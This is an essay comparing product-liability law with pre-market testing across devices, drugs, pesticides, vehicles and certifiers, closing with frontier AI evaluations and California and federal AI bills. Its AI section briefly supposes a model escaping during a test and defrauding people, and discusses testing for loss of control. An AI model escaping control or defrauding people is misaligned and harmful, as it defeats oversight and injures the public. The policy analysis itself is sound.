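Lora Lohr, the plaintiff in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, allegedly because of a defective wire. The FDA had let Medtronic sell the wire because it was substantially equivalent to devices already on the market in 1976. Such reviews took the agency about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for full premarket approval. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed, reasoning that the lighter review compared the device with an older one and did not require any particular design, so a jury's finding about the design would not conflict with a federal requirement.

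In 1996, a balloon catheter with full premarket approval burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it to ten atmospheres, two above the limit on its label. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court ruled against him 8–1. The FDA had examined this specific device, and Medtronic needed the agency's permission to change the design or label in ways that affected safety. A jury verdict requiring a safer catheter would therefore add to the federal requirements. Justice Antonin Scalia argued that jurors see the patient a device has injured but not those it has helped, whereas the FDA weighs both.

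The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists negligence in design, testing, manufacturing and labelling among the claims that approval can bar. A patient can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty, for example if the factory departed from the approved design. But she cannot sue over the maker deceiving the FDA, because the Supreme Court held in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that punishing such fraud is the agency's job. Full approval therefore strongly protects the maker, even though the maker largely supplied the evidence for that approval.

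### Why drug patients can sue and weedkiller users cannot

Prescription drugs go through at least as much testing as the most closely reviewed devices, yet their makers get less protection from lawsuits. The drug statute has no pre-emption clause for prescription drugs, so a maker seeking pre-emption must show that state law conflicts with federal law.

Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan into a vein and some of it reached an artery. The label warned of the danger but did not forbid that method of injection. A jury awarded her $7.4 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the judgment 6–3 in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). FDA rules let the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning before seeking approval, so Wyeth could have obeyed both federal and state law. Wyeth would have had a defence only if it had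 clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning. The Court also noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor thousands of drugs, and that lawsuits uncover hazards the agency has missed.

Two years later the Court barred similar claims against makers of generic drugs. Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had taken generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug. Public Citizen's *PLIVA v. Mensing* links its long-term use to tardive dyskinesia, a debilitating neurological disorder. Generic makers must copy the brand-name label, and Davis Graham & Stubbs' *Sidestepping Preemption* explains that federal law prohibited them from strengthening it on their own. The Court therefore held, five to four, that they could not have obeyed a state duty to add a warning.

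The outcome depends on which version of the same drug the pharmacist supplied, and the majority conceded that this would make little sense to the two women. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the makers could at least have asked the FDA to change the label. The women's lawyer said the ruling left generic makers "absolutely no incentive whatsoever to police themselves", according to the Associated Press. The FDA proposed in 2013 to let generic makers update their own labels, but withdrew the proposal in 2018.

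*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) clarified when a brand-name maker can use the defence from *Wyeth*. Hundreds of patients claimed that Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax had caused unusual fractures of the thigh bone. Merck had proposed a warning about stress fractures and the FDA had rejected it, but the patients argued that the agency had objected only to the wording. The Court held that a judge, not a jury, should decide whether the defence applies. The maker must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA told the maker it would not approve the change. A company that hides a study from the agency therefore loses the defence, which gives makers some reason to disclose bad results.

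Pesticide makers now have much better protection. Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* covers *Monsanto v. Durnell*, which the Supreme Court decided by seven votes to two on 25 June 2026. John Durnell had developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma after years of spraying the weedkiller Roundup. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label did not warn of cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, as probably carcinogenic in 2015, but the EPA disagreed and had approved the label without a cancer warning.

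The federal pesticide statute bars state labelling requirements that are "in addition to or different from" federal ones. The central issue was whether the EPA's approval of a label counts as a federal requirement, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh held that it does, so a state court could not demand a cancer warning that the approved label lacked. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch dissented. The decision blocked thousands of lawsuits, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026). The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to apply to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods, which are covered by statutes with similar clauses.

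Monsanto won even though the evidence behind the EPA's view was contested. In 2022 a federal appeals court had thrown out the agency's latest finding that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, because the agency had not adequately justified it. But the approved label stayed in force. The Supreme Court had held in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005) that the pre-emption clause covers only labelling and packaging, so people can still sue on the grounds that a pesticide was badly designed or that its maker tested it carelessly. Those claims are usually harder to prove than a failure to warn.

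How well a passed test protects a maker in court therefore has little to do with the quality of the test. A drug maker can lose a lawsuit over its label even after running trials on thousands of patients, and a pesticide maker can win one even if its label rests on disputed evidence. Only the contrast between *Lohr* and *Riegel* depends much on how thoroughly the agency examined the product. The other results follow from the wording of each statute and from whether the maker could have changed its label on its own.

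### Nuclear plants and aircraft

Strict federal regulation does not always bar lawsuits. Karen Silkwood worked in a laboratory at Kerr-McGee's plutonium plant in Oklahoma. In November 1974 she and her apartment were contaminated with plutonium, and she died in a car crash about a week later. Her father sued over the contamination. The company argued that it had substantially complied with federal safety rules, but a jury awarded $505,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

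The Supreme Court had recently held that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. It nevertheless ruled five to four in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) that federal law did not bar the punitive award. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, it had assumed that victims could sue under state law. The majority admitted a tension between forbidding states to regulate a plant and letting a state jury punish its owner, but thought Congress had chosen to tolerate it. The parties later settled for $1.38 million.

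Compliance has since become more valuable to nuclear operators. Congress amended Price-Anderson in 1988 to make claims over nuclear accidents federal, with state law applying only where it is consistent with the Act. Several appeals courts have concluded that the federal limits on radiation doses define the operator's duty of care. In those courts, a reliable measurement below the limit is close to a complete defence, even if the claimant's expert considers the limit too high.

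Aircraft makers have had less success. David Sikkelee died in 2005 when his Cessna crashed after taking off in North Carolina. His widow blamed a faulty carburettor design in the engine, whose type certificate dated from the 1960s. The trial judge thought federal law governed the whole field of aviation safety and that the certificate showed compliance with it. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that federal law did not govern the whole field of aircraft design. It treated the certificate as proof that the design met minimum standards, which left state law free to require more. Congress had also limited lawsuits over old aircraft in 1994, which it would have had little reason to do if certification already barred them.

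The engine's maker could still argue that there was a direct conflict, since it needed FAA approval to change the design. In 2018 the same court rejected that argument too, because the maker had not shown that the FAA would have refused the change.

### Cars: makers certify themselves

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet federal standards. No American official has to approve a new car before it goes on sale.

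1. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets a measurable standard and describes the test it will use to check it. A standard for frontal crashes, for example, limits the forces on dummies when a car hits a barrier at a given speed.
2. The manufacturer decides how to satisfy itself that the car complies. It may run the official test, run a different one or rely on calculations, but it must take reasonable care.
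3. It attaches a label certifying compliance and sells the car.
4. NHTSA buys some models from dealers and tests them. It also studies complaints and the reports of deaths, injuries and defects that manufacturers must file.
5. If a car fails a standard or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall it and fix it free of charge. NHTSA can order a recall and seek fines.

Self-certification lets manufacturers launch cars quickly and spares the government the cost of examining every model. But unlike the device maker in *Riegel*, a car maker cannot argue that federal experts reviewed its design. Congress also provided that compliance with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law, which is made by judges and includes most tort law.

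That provision did not save Alexis Geier's claim. She crashed a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in 1992 and argued that it should have had an airbag. The standard for 1987 cars required only 10% of a manufacturer's cars to have passive restraints, which protect people without any action on their part, and let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against her because a state duty to fit airbags in every car would have obstructed the Transportation Department's plan. The department wanted a mix of devices, partly to compare them in use and partly because it feared that people would turn against airbags.

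Thanh Williamson died in 2002 in the rear of a Mazda minivan. Her seat had only a lap belt, and the federal standard allowed manufacturers to install either that or a lap-and-shoulder belt. Mazda relied on *Geier*, but in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) the Court ruled unanimously for her family. The department had allowed lap belts mainly because it doubted that shoulder belts in those seats were worth the cost, and it had no wider reason to preserve the manufacturers' choice. If every option in a federal standard barred lawsuits, the Act's minimum standards would in effect be maximums.

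### Crash tests in the Pinto case and data from a Tesla

In court, a manufacturer's own test results can count for more than its compliance with safety standards. In May 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The petrol tank ruptured and the Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. No federal standard for rear impacts applied to the car, and Ford pointed out that the Pinto met the standards that did exist.

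The claimants in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) had Ford's crash tests, which showed that a barrier striking the car from behind at about 21 miles per hour could puncture the fuel tank, and that modified cars performed better. The California Court of Appeal listed possible fixes with their costs. A nylon bladder inside the tank would have cost $5.25 to $8 per car. For $15.30, a stronger rear structure and other changes would have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour. The tests were therefore evidence of both the risk and the precaution, as the Hand formula requires, and showed that Ford had known about both before selling the car.

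In 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the result. Later in 1978, NHTSA concluded from its own tests that the tank was defective, and Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars. A 1977 magazine exposé had also put pressure on Ford, but regulators acted only after the verdict.

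The crash tests did more harm to Ford's case than the famous memo that many accounts focus on, which the Grimshaw jury never saw. In the memo, Ford compared the cost of reducing fuel leaks with the value of the lives saved. It multiplied $11 by 12.5 million vehicles to get $137 million, far more than its estimate of $49.5 million for the deaths, injuries and burnt vehicles. Ford had prepared these figures for the regulator, and they covered the whole industry's sales. They were about leaks when vehicles rolled over, so the crash tests were much more relevant to a rear impact.

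Evidence in recent cases has included data from the vehicle. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a dropped phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the crash killed a 22-year-old woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee accepted that he had been careless. The claimants argued that Tesla should also pay because it had let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for and had exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla blamed only McGee, who had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator.

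There was no federal performance standard for a system like Autopilot, so Tesla had no passed test to rely on. The car had sent Tesla data about the crash, but Tesla told the claimants it could not find the data. The claimants' expert then recovered it from the car's computer. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

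Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla. The brief opposes any duty to adopt non-standard features in cars, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reject the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August.

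Tesla faces a similar dispute over tests in another Florida case, which concerns the death of a 19-year-old. Her family has asked a judge to end the case in the family's favour because Tesla allegedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests, Law360 reports in *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*.

### What happened when immunity came or went

If liability makes products safer, injuries should rise when it is removed and fall when it is restored. If liability mainly deters firms from making useful products, immunity should increase innovation. Researchers have tested these predictions best on medical devices, because *Riegel* suddenly protected one group of devices and not another.

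Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. They measured innovation by whether a firm applied to the FDA to sell a new product of a given type that year. For device types that at some point led to mass lawsuits against a firm, the firm applied in about 37% of years outside litigation. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, that rate fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. The rate also fell for other firms making the same type of device, by about half as much. Defendants' applications for other types of product did not fall, and new applications recovered from about the second year after the litigation ended.

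After *Riegel*, lawsuits over fully approved devices fell relative to those over high-risk devices that had passed only the lighter review. Among fully approved devices, litigation was also no longer linked to fewer new products. Galasso and Luo suggest that the remaining lawsuits concerned manufacturing faults, which give a firm less reason to delay a new design.

Litigation also seemed to make new devices safer. Devices that firms introduced during or after lawsuits had fewer reports of injury and death than earlier ones, and such reports made up a smaller share of all reported problems. But the researchers had no data on how often doctors used each device, so fewer reports could mean fewer patients, or healthier ones. Defendants also filed more safety-related patents during litigation, which supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on how often devices were used. The study did not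 test whether fully approved devices became more dangerous once *Riegel* protected them, which is what critics of the decision would most want to know.

Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA kept about 5.8 million reports of device problems out of its public database because their format did not fit. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely but hidden ones did not. Claimants' lawyers evidently search the database for cases. However, the FDA did not let firms report deaths and some serious injuries through the hidden system, so the hidden reports may have been less likely to lead to lawsuits anyway.

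*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that after *Riegel*, approvals rose for high-risk types of device relative to low-risk ones. This suggests that manufacturers responded to the immunity by taking risks they would previously have avoided. The increase could still be good for patients if some of the new devices treat serious illnesses.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compares types of device that the FDA moved to a lower risk class with similar types that it left alone. When the agency moved devices such as ventilator tubing from moderate regulation to the lowest class, which requires no testing, reports of injuries and other problems fell significantly and more new firms entered the market. Rogers attributes the improvement to lawsuits, because the makers no longer had federal clearance to protect them. The gains were largest among big firms,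 which fits this explanation because small firms are more often unable to pay damages.

The explanation is plausible but far from certain. Rogers counted reports without adjusting for use, though he argues that use rose and that an adjustment would strengthen the result. The explanation also depends on moderately regulated devices having been mostly protected from lawsuits in the 1990s, which is doubtful after the *Lohr* decision in 1996. The FDA also chose these devices partly because they had caused few problems. The study is weak evidence for replacing tests with lawsuits where a failure could kill many people.

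Studies of drugs and vaccines are less favourable to liability. Philipson, Sun and Goldman found that prices fell and safety did not measurably change after Congress sharply cut vaccine makers' liability in 1988. They suggest that the FDA's requirements already made firms take enough care. Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2020), in *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability*, found that a greater risk of punitive damages was associated with more prescription drug use in states that did not cap damages for pain and suffering, and less in states that did. Their explanation is that drug companies operate nationally while doctors work locally, so shifting liability from doctors to companies in one state can change prescribing there more than it changes the drug.

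Under a 1995 Michigan law, a company was not liable for a drug that the FDA had approved and that complied with the approval. The law made exceptions for companies that bribed or misled the agency, but a federal appeals court held in 2004 that a claimant could use them only if the federal government had found the fraud or bribery. According to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate*, witnesses told a state Senate committee that the immunity had kept residents out of many national drug cases. The repeal of the immunity took effect on 13 February 2024. Faegre Drinker's *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision* (2024) notes that Michigan law still presumes, subject to rebuttal, that a company is not liable, and still caps damages for non-economic losses such as pain.

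Nobody seems to have studied how Michigan's immunity affected drug safety. The effect would be hard to measure, because Michigan has only about 3% of the American population and drug companies sell the same pills there as everywhere else. Nationwide immunity could still be harmful even if Michigan's had no measurable effect on safety there. The Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency thought that repeal might change how companies market drugs and how doctors prescribe them, but could not estimate the financial effect.

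The evidence on immunity is thin overall. RAND's *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation* reviewed claims that drug liability discourages innovation or deters misconduct, and found no empirical evidence that either effect is widespread or decisive. The device studies are better and make it unlikely that lawsuits cause a general collapse in innovation, but they do not establish how many injuries immunity causes.

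### Can victims sue the certifier?

If a product passes a test it should have failed, the maker is still the obvious defendant. Victims have more reason to sue the certifier when the maker has no money, as happened with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women.

PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. In Europe, manufacturers choose and pay the private certifiers, called notified bodies, that assess such devices. PIP used TÜV Rheinland, a German testing firm, which had audited its quality system since 1997. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, its founder later went to prison, and thousands of women sued TÜV Rheinland.

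TÜV Rheinland argued that its job was to check the design file and the quality system, not to look for fraud. One of the women, Elisabeth Schmitt, took her case through the German courts, which asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law required. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records, but that if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court said certification was meant to protect patients, but left it to national law whether they could sue over a careless audit.

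German and French courts then reached different answers. Schmitt lost because the German courts found no sign that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious. In 2020 Germany's highest civil court accepted in another PIP case that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients, and sent that case back for a closer look at the facts. In 2021, however, the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, partly because its auditors had not properly checked PIP's purchases of the approved gel, which were too small for the number of implants it made.

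American law also allows such claims in some circumstances. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp* (1967), a federal court in Delaware held that Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation, could be liable to people injured by a fire extinguisher if it had negligently approved the design. A claimant must show that the private certifier was careless, and since most certifiers check only samples and documents, passing a defective product is not enough to prove carelessness. Claims against government certifiers usually fail, as the Varig families found.

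Liability gives a certifier a reason to resist the client that pays it. It may also make certification more expensive or drive small certifiers out of business. A certifier that earns a few thousand euros from an audit could hardly pay for injuries to thousands of patients. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices therefore supplements lawsuits by requiring notified bodies to carry liability insurance and to make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer they audit at least once every five years.

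## AI since 2023: has testing displaced liability and international agreements?

The organisations that test frontier AI models have mostly had no power to keep a model off the market, whereas a European certifier can block a breast implant by rejecting its design. Britain set up a government testing team in 2023, other countries followed, and nonprofits such as METR grew alongside them. These testers got access to new models through voluntary agreements, and hardly any laws specified what should happen if a model did badly. With boilers, aircraft and drugs, legislators usually required inspections or tests first, and the methods improved afterwards. With AI, the methods began to develop before tests were required, so the claim that testing has displaced liability and international agreements is more plausible for AI than for most older technologies.

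### The argument that evaluations get in the way

The ControlAI adviser who considers evaluations harmful argues that they make sense only if a law forbids companies to build or release dangerous models. On this view, people worried about AI should have worked to get such a law passed but put their effort into testing instead. Evaluations also reverse the burden of proof. If experts warn that a technology might kill everyone, its makers should have to show that it won't, but evaluations let development continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. A clean result proves little, and Britain's AI Security Institute accepts that its tests cannot show that a system is safe.

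The adviser also complains that evaluators depend on the companies they test. Developers control access to their models, including its timing and confidentiality terms, and many evaluators used to work for them. METR's chief executive has acknowledged that its early work was not meaningful oversight, partly because METR had no formal permission to alert anyone to a problem.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use evaluations to influence legislation. They note that companies describe the science of evaluation as rigorous when defending their own safety policies, but as still in its early stages when discussing regulation. The first description suggests that companies can govern themselves, and the second that governments should wait. Research grants and testing partnerships reinforce both impressions. Yew and Judge do not claim that evaluations are useless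 for safety.

One of their examples is a 2024 letter about California's SB 1047, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the newness of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". But Anthropic had also suggested that the bill rely more on holding developers responsible after a catastrophe, with the quality of their safety plans as a factor. The company was arguing that because tests were weak, the law should favor liability over prescribed testing, which is roughly the opposite of testing displacing liability.

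Abdu and Jacobs add that in most industries an evaluation checks a product against a standard that experts, makers and users have already agreed on. In AI, the evaluations came before any such standard, and people talk about them as if they were the standard. Without an agreed set of tests, a company can choose the ones that suit it. The criticism is fair, although private methods can also become law, as the boiler code of 1914 did.

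Leicht worries that when a company releases a model despite an evaluator's alarming report, everyone gets used to ignoring such reports. If no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can cite the warnings as false alarms. Leicht suggests attaching a plain recommendation to each set of results, ranging from no release to release without limits, so that people can later check whether it was sound. This would take little extra work and might also help claimants, since a company that had overridden a written recommendation not to release its model would struggle to argue that it had not foreseen the danger.

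Some laws now use the results of safety tests, so the complaint that none do is out of date. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and several American states have passed laws on frontier developers. Such laws are hard to enforce without working tests, and legislators can more easily require companies to use evaluators if those evaluators already exist. The complaint about the burden of proof is stronger, but American drug law took from 1906 to 1962 to put the full burden on manufacturers, and it relied on better clinical trials to do so. The complaint about evaluators' dependence on developers seems the hardest to dismiss. A law can guarantee access to the model, but an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays still has a reason to be lenient, as the notified bodies did.

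Anthropic no longer argues for waiting. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), Amodei called in June 2026 for regulation modelled on the FAA. Qualified third parties would test large models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and models that failed could be blocked or withdrawn. Anthropic can afford such tests better than most of its smaller rivals, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal. Still, it is proposing binding law, although Yew and Judge use it as an example of a company avoiding such law.

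### What the money shows

If testing crowds out lawmaking by absorbing scarce resources, budgets should reflect it. Britain initially gave its testing team £100 million, and the institute that grew out of it has received about £66 million a year. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Canada promised 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. Nobody seems to have produced a comparable figure for work on AI liability or treaties, which mostly takes the form of time spent by officials, academics and campaigners, so testing's share of the total cannot be calculated.

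Rising budgets for testing would prove displacement only if work on laws had shrunk or grown more slowly as a result. But in 2025 every American state considered bills on AI, and 38 states adopted about 100 measures between them, though many dealt with narrow subjects such as deepfakes.

Opponents of regulation have also spent far more than some of the testers. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. That is about ten times what Congress first gave the American institute. Yew and Judge cite a finding that the number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. Lobbying is usually a simpler explanation for an AI bill's failure than the cost of evaluations.

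Experts' time may be a better measure of displacement than money, because few people understand frontier models well enough to test them, and those same people could help draft rules for them. No figures exist on how they divide their time. Leicht also points out that the same donors often fund both evaluators and the policy groups that campaign for evaluations. Those groups may well favour testing over other policies for that reason, but this is also hard to measure.

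### The withdrawn EU directive

Officials' stated reasons are better evidence than budgets, and the EU's AI Liability Directive is the obvious case. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people harmed by an AI system through someone's fault. It would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it, and presume a breach of duty if they refused.

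The proposal would also have made causation easier to prove. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system that misses a patient's tumour, and she shows that the system's provider skipped accuracy checks required by the AI Act. Under ordinary negligence law, she would also have to prove that skipping them caused the mistake, which may be impossible if nobody can explain the system's output. Under the directive, she would have had to show that the mistake had harmed her and that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output, and the provider could have tried to rebut that presumption.

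Testing and liability were therefore two parts of one plan. The AI Act would make companies run tests and keep records, and the directive would let victims use them in liability claims. Dropping the directive left the testing requirements without the liability rules meant to accompany them.

The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, later said that a directive would not have produced uniform rules because each country would have implemented it differently. Some members of the European Parliament had objected to the timing. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who drafted an opinion for the internal market committee, thought a liability directive was premature while the AI Act was so new. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, also made a second liability law look less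 urgent.

None of them argued that tests made lawsuits unnecessary. Złotowski's argument is displacement in a looser sense, because it treated the AI Act, a large regulation that includes tests, as a reason to postpone a law on compensation. The argument would be more persuasive if the Act had kept to its timetable. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk systems, the same duties the directive would have helped victims enforce.

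Britain is a clearer example. In October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand, and in the same speech announced an institute to test AI models. In 2024 the government said it would legislate once its understanding of the risks had matured. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won that year's election, but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. Ministers said they were waiting for more evidence but never specified how much would be enough, which is the situation Casper and his co-authors had warned about.

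### SB 1047, a bill that joined testing to liability

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used an exceptional amount of computing power. Before releasing a model, its developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The developer would also have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation led to serious harm or an imminent threat, the state's attorney general could have sued.

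Tests were central to this duty. A developer that released a model without safeguards after finding a dangerous capability would have struggled to claim it had taken reasonable care, and one that failed to test for such capabilities would have broken the duty to assess. The bill would therefore have ruled out the deliberate ignorance that Wagner described among chemical manufacturers.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors opposed the bill. They objected mainly to developers being held responsible for what other people did with their models, and argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate AI. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, wanted exceptions for models that anyone can download, according to Yew and Judge. Wiener dropped a planned state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Amodei then told the governor,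 Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, not by how people used them, and that it lacked an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. It kept the published safety plans and whistleblower protections, but not the duty of reasonable care. An early version also required an annual independent audit, but the Assembly committee notes that this requirement was removed. The loss of both is awkward for the claim that testing has displaced liability, because if it had, we would expect the audit to have survived. The companies and their allies seem to have resisted any binding requirement.

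### Trading audits for immunity

A few proposals openly offer less liability in return for more testing. The best developed is *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025).

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies, which must be technically competent and independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer may choose to join one. The body publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
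3. A certified developer gets a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The protection does not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behaviour by the developer, and the private body can withdraw it for breaking the standards.
5. The commission regularly audits the private bodies and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations.

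Ball accepts that a developer should pay if its model escapes during a test and starts defrauding people. The proposal concerns misuse by customers, and telephone and electricity companies are not normally liable for that either. Ball argues that almost every human action involves intelligence, so courts would struggle to say which misuses of an intelligent machine its developer could not have foreseen. A single jury could also set a poor standard for a whole industry. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people, since only about half of the money paid reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the American vaccine scheme.

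The comparison with telephones is not very convincing, because a telephone company cannot listen to every call, whereas an AI developer can often detect and refuse a dangerous request. Ball lists such monitoring among the safeguards developers should provide. Ball's outline also removes the claim against the developer without providing a fund like the one that pays victims under the vaccine scheme.

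Whether the trade would improve safety depends on how good the lawsuits are that it replaces. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and halves a 1% annual chance that somebody will misuse a model to do $500 million of harm. It prevents an expected loss of

$$0.005 \times \$500\text{ million} = \$2.5\text{ million},$$

so leaving it out is negligent under the Hand formula. If victims would win full compensation half the time, the safeguard saves the developer $1.25 million in expected damages, and the developer will fit it. With a safe harbour it saves nothing, and the developer will fit it only if the private body insists. But if victims would win only one time in ten, the saving is $250,000 and liability would not have persuaded the developer either. A competent certifier would then be an improvement.

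The low figure may be closer to the truth for now, because victims of AI-assisted crime have so much trouble proving causation. The immunity therefore takes less away from victims than it seems to. It is also less valuable to developers, who may not accept demanding audits in exchange for protection from lawsuits they expect to win.

### What became of the trade in California

Senator Jerry McNerney put a stronger version of the idea into a California bill, SB 813, in March 2025. Fathom sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers. Certification would have been a complete defence against claims for personal injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. It would have protected both the developer of a certified system and the businesses that used it.

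The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, neither the company nor the developer would have owed the pedestrian's family anything. The committee's analysis also warned that competing certifiers would be tempted to lower their standards to attract clients, and that companies would have a reason not to look for dangers after certification. California's trial lawyers said courts could already consider a good certificate when deciding whether a firm had been careful.

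Business groups also opposed the bill, even though it offered immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce disliked its vague criteria and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. McNerney agreed to weaken the immunity, and later versions of the bill dropped it.

| Version of SB 813 | What certification would do in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat a claim for injury or property damage unless the misconduct was intentional |
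| As amended after the April 2025 hearing | Create a presumption that the developer took due care, which the claimant could rebut |
| June 2026 | No special protection. Breaking a published standard would not create liability by itself |
| Enacted in 2026 | The official summary mentions no protection from lawsuits |

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). It gives a state agency until January 2028 to set up a system for selecting "independent verification organisations", which will assess the risks of AI systems. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. California refused to give up liability in exchange for audits, but it also does not require any company to be audited.

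### Federal bills and pre-emption

In Congress, the more common proposal has been to override state rules in exchange for federal ones. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to block most state regulation of AI for ten years while offering almost nothing in return, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That June, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill closer to Ball's proposal. It would have protected developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their AI if the developers published details of how their models worked and performed.

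More recent drafts would require more of developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to the California Assembly committee, large developers would have to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year, and a federal centre could refer its findings to the attorney general. An AI safety group thought this did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

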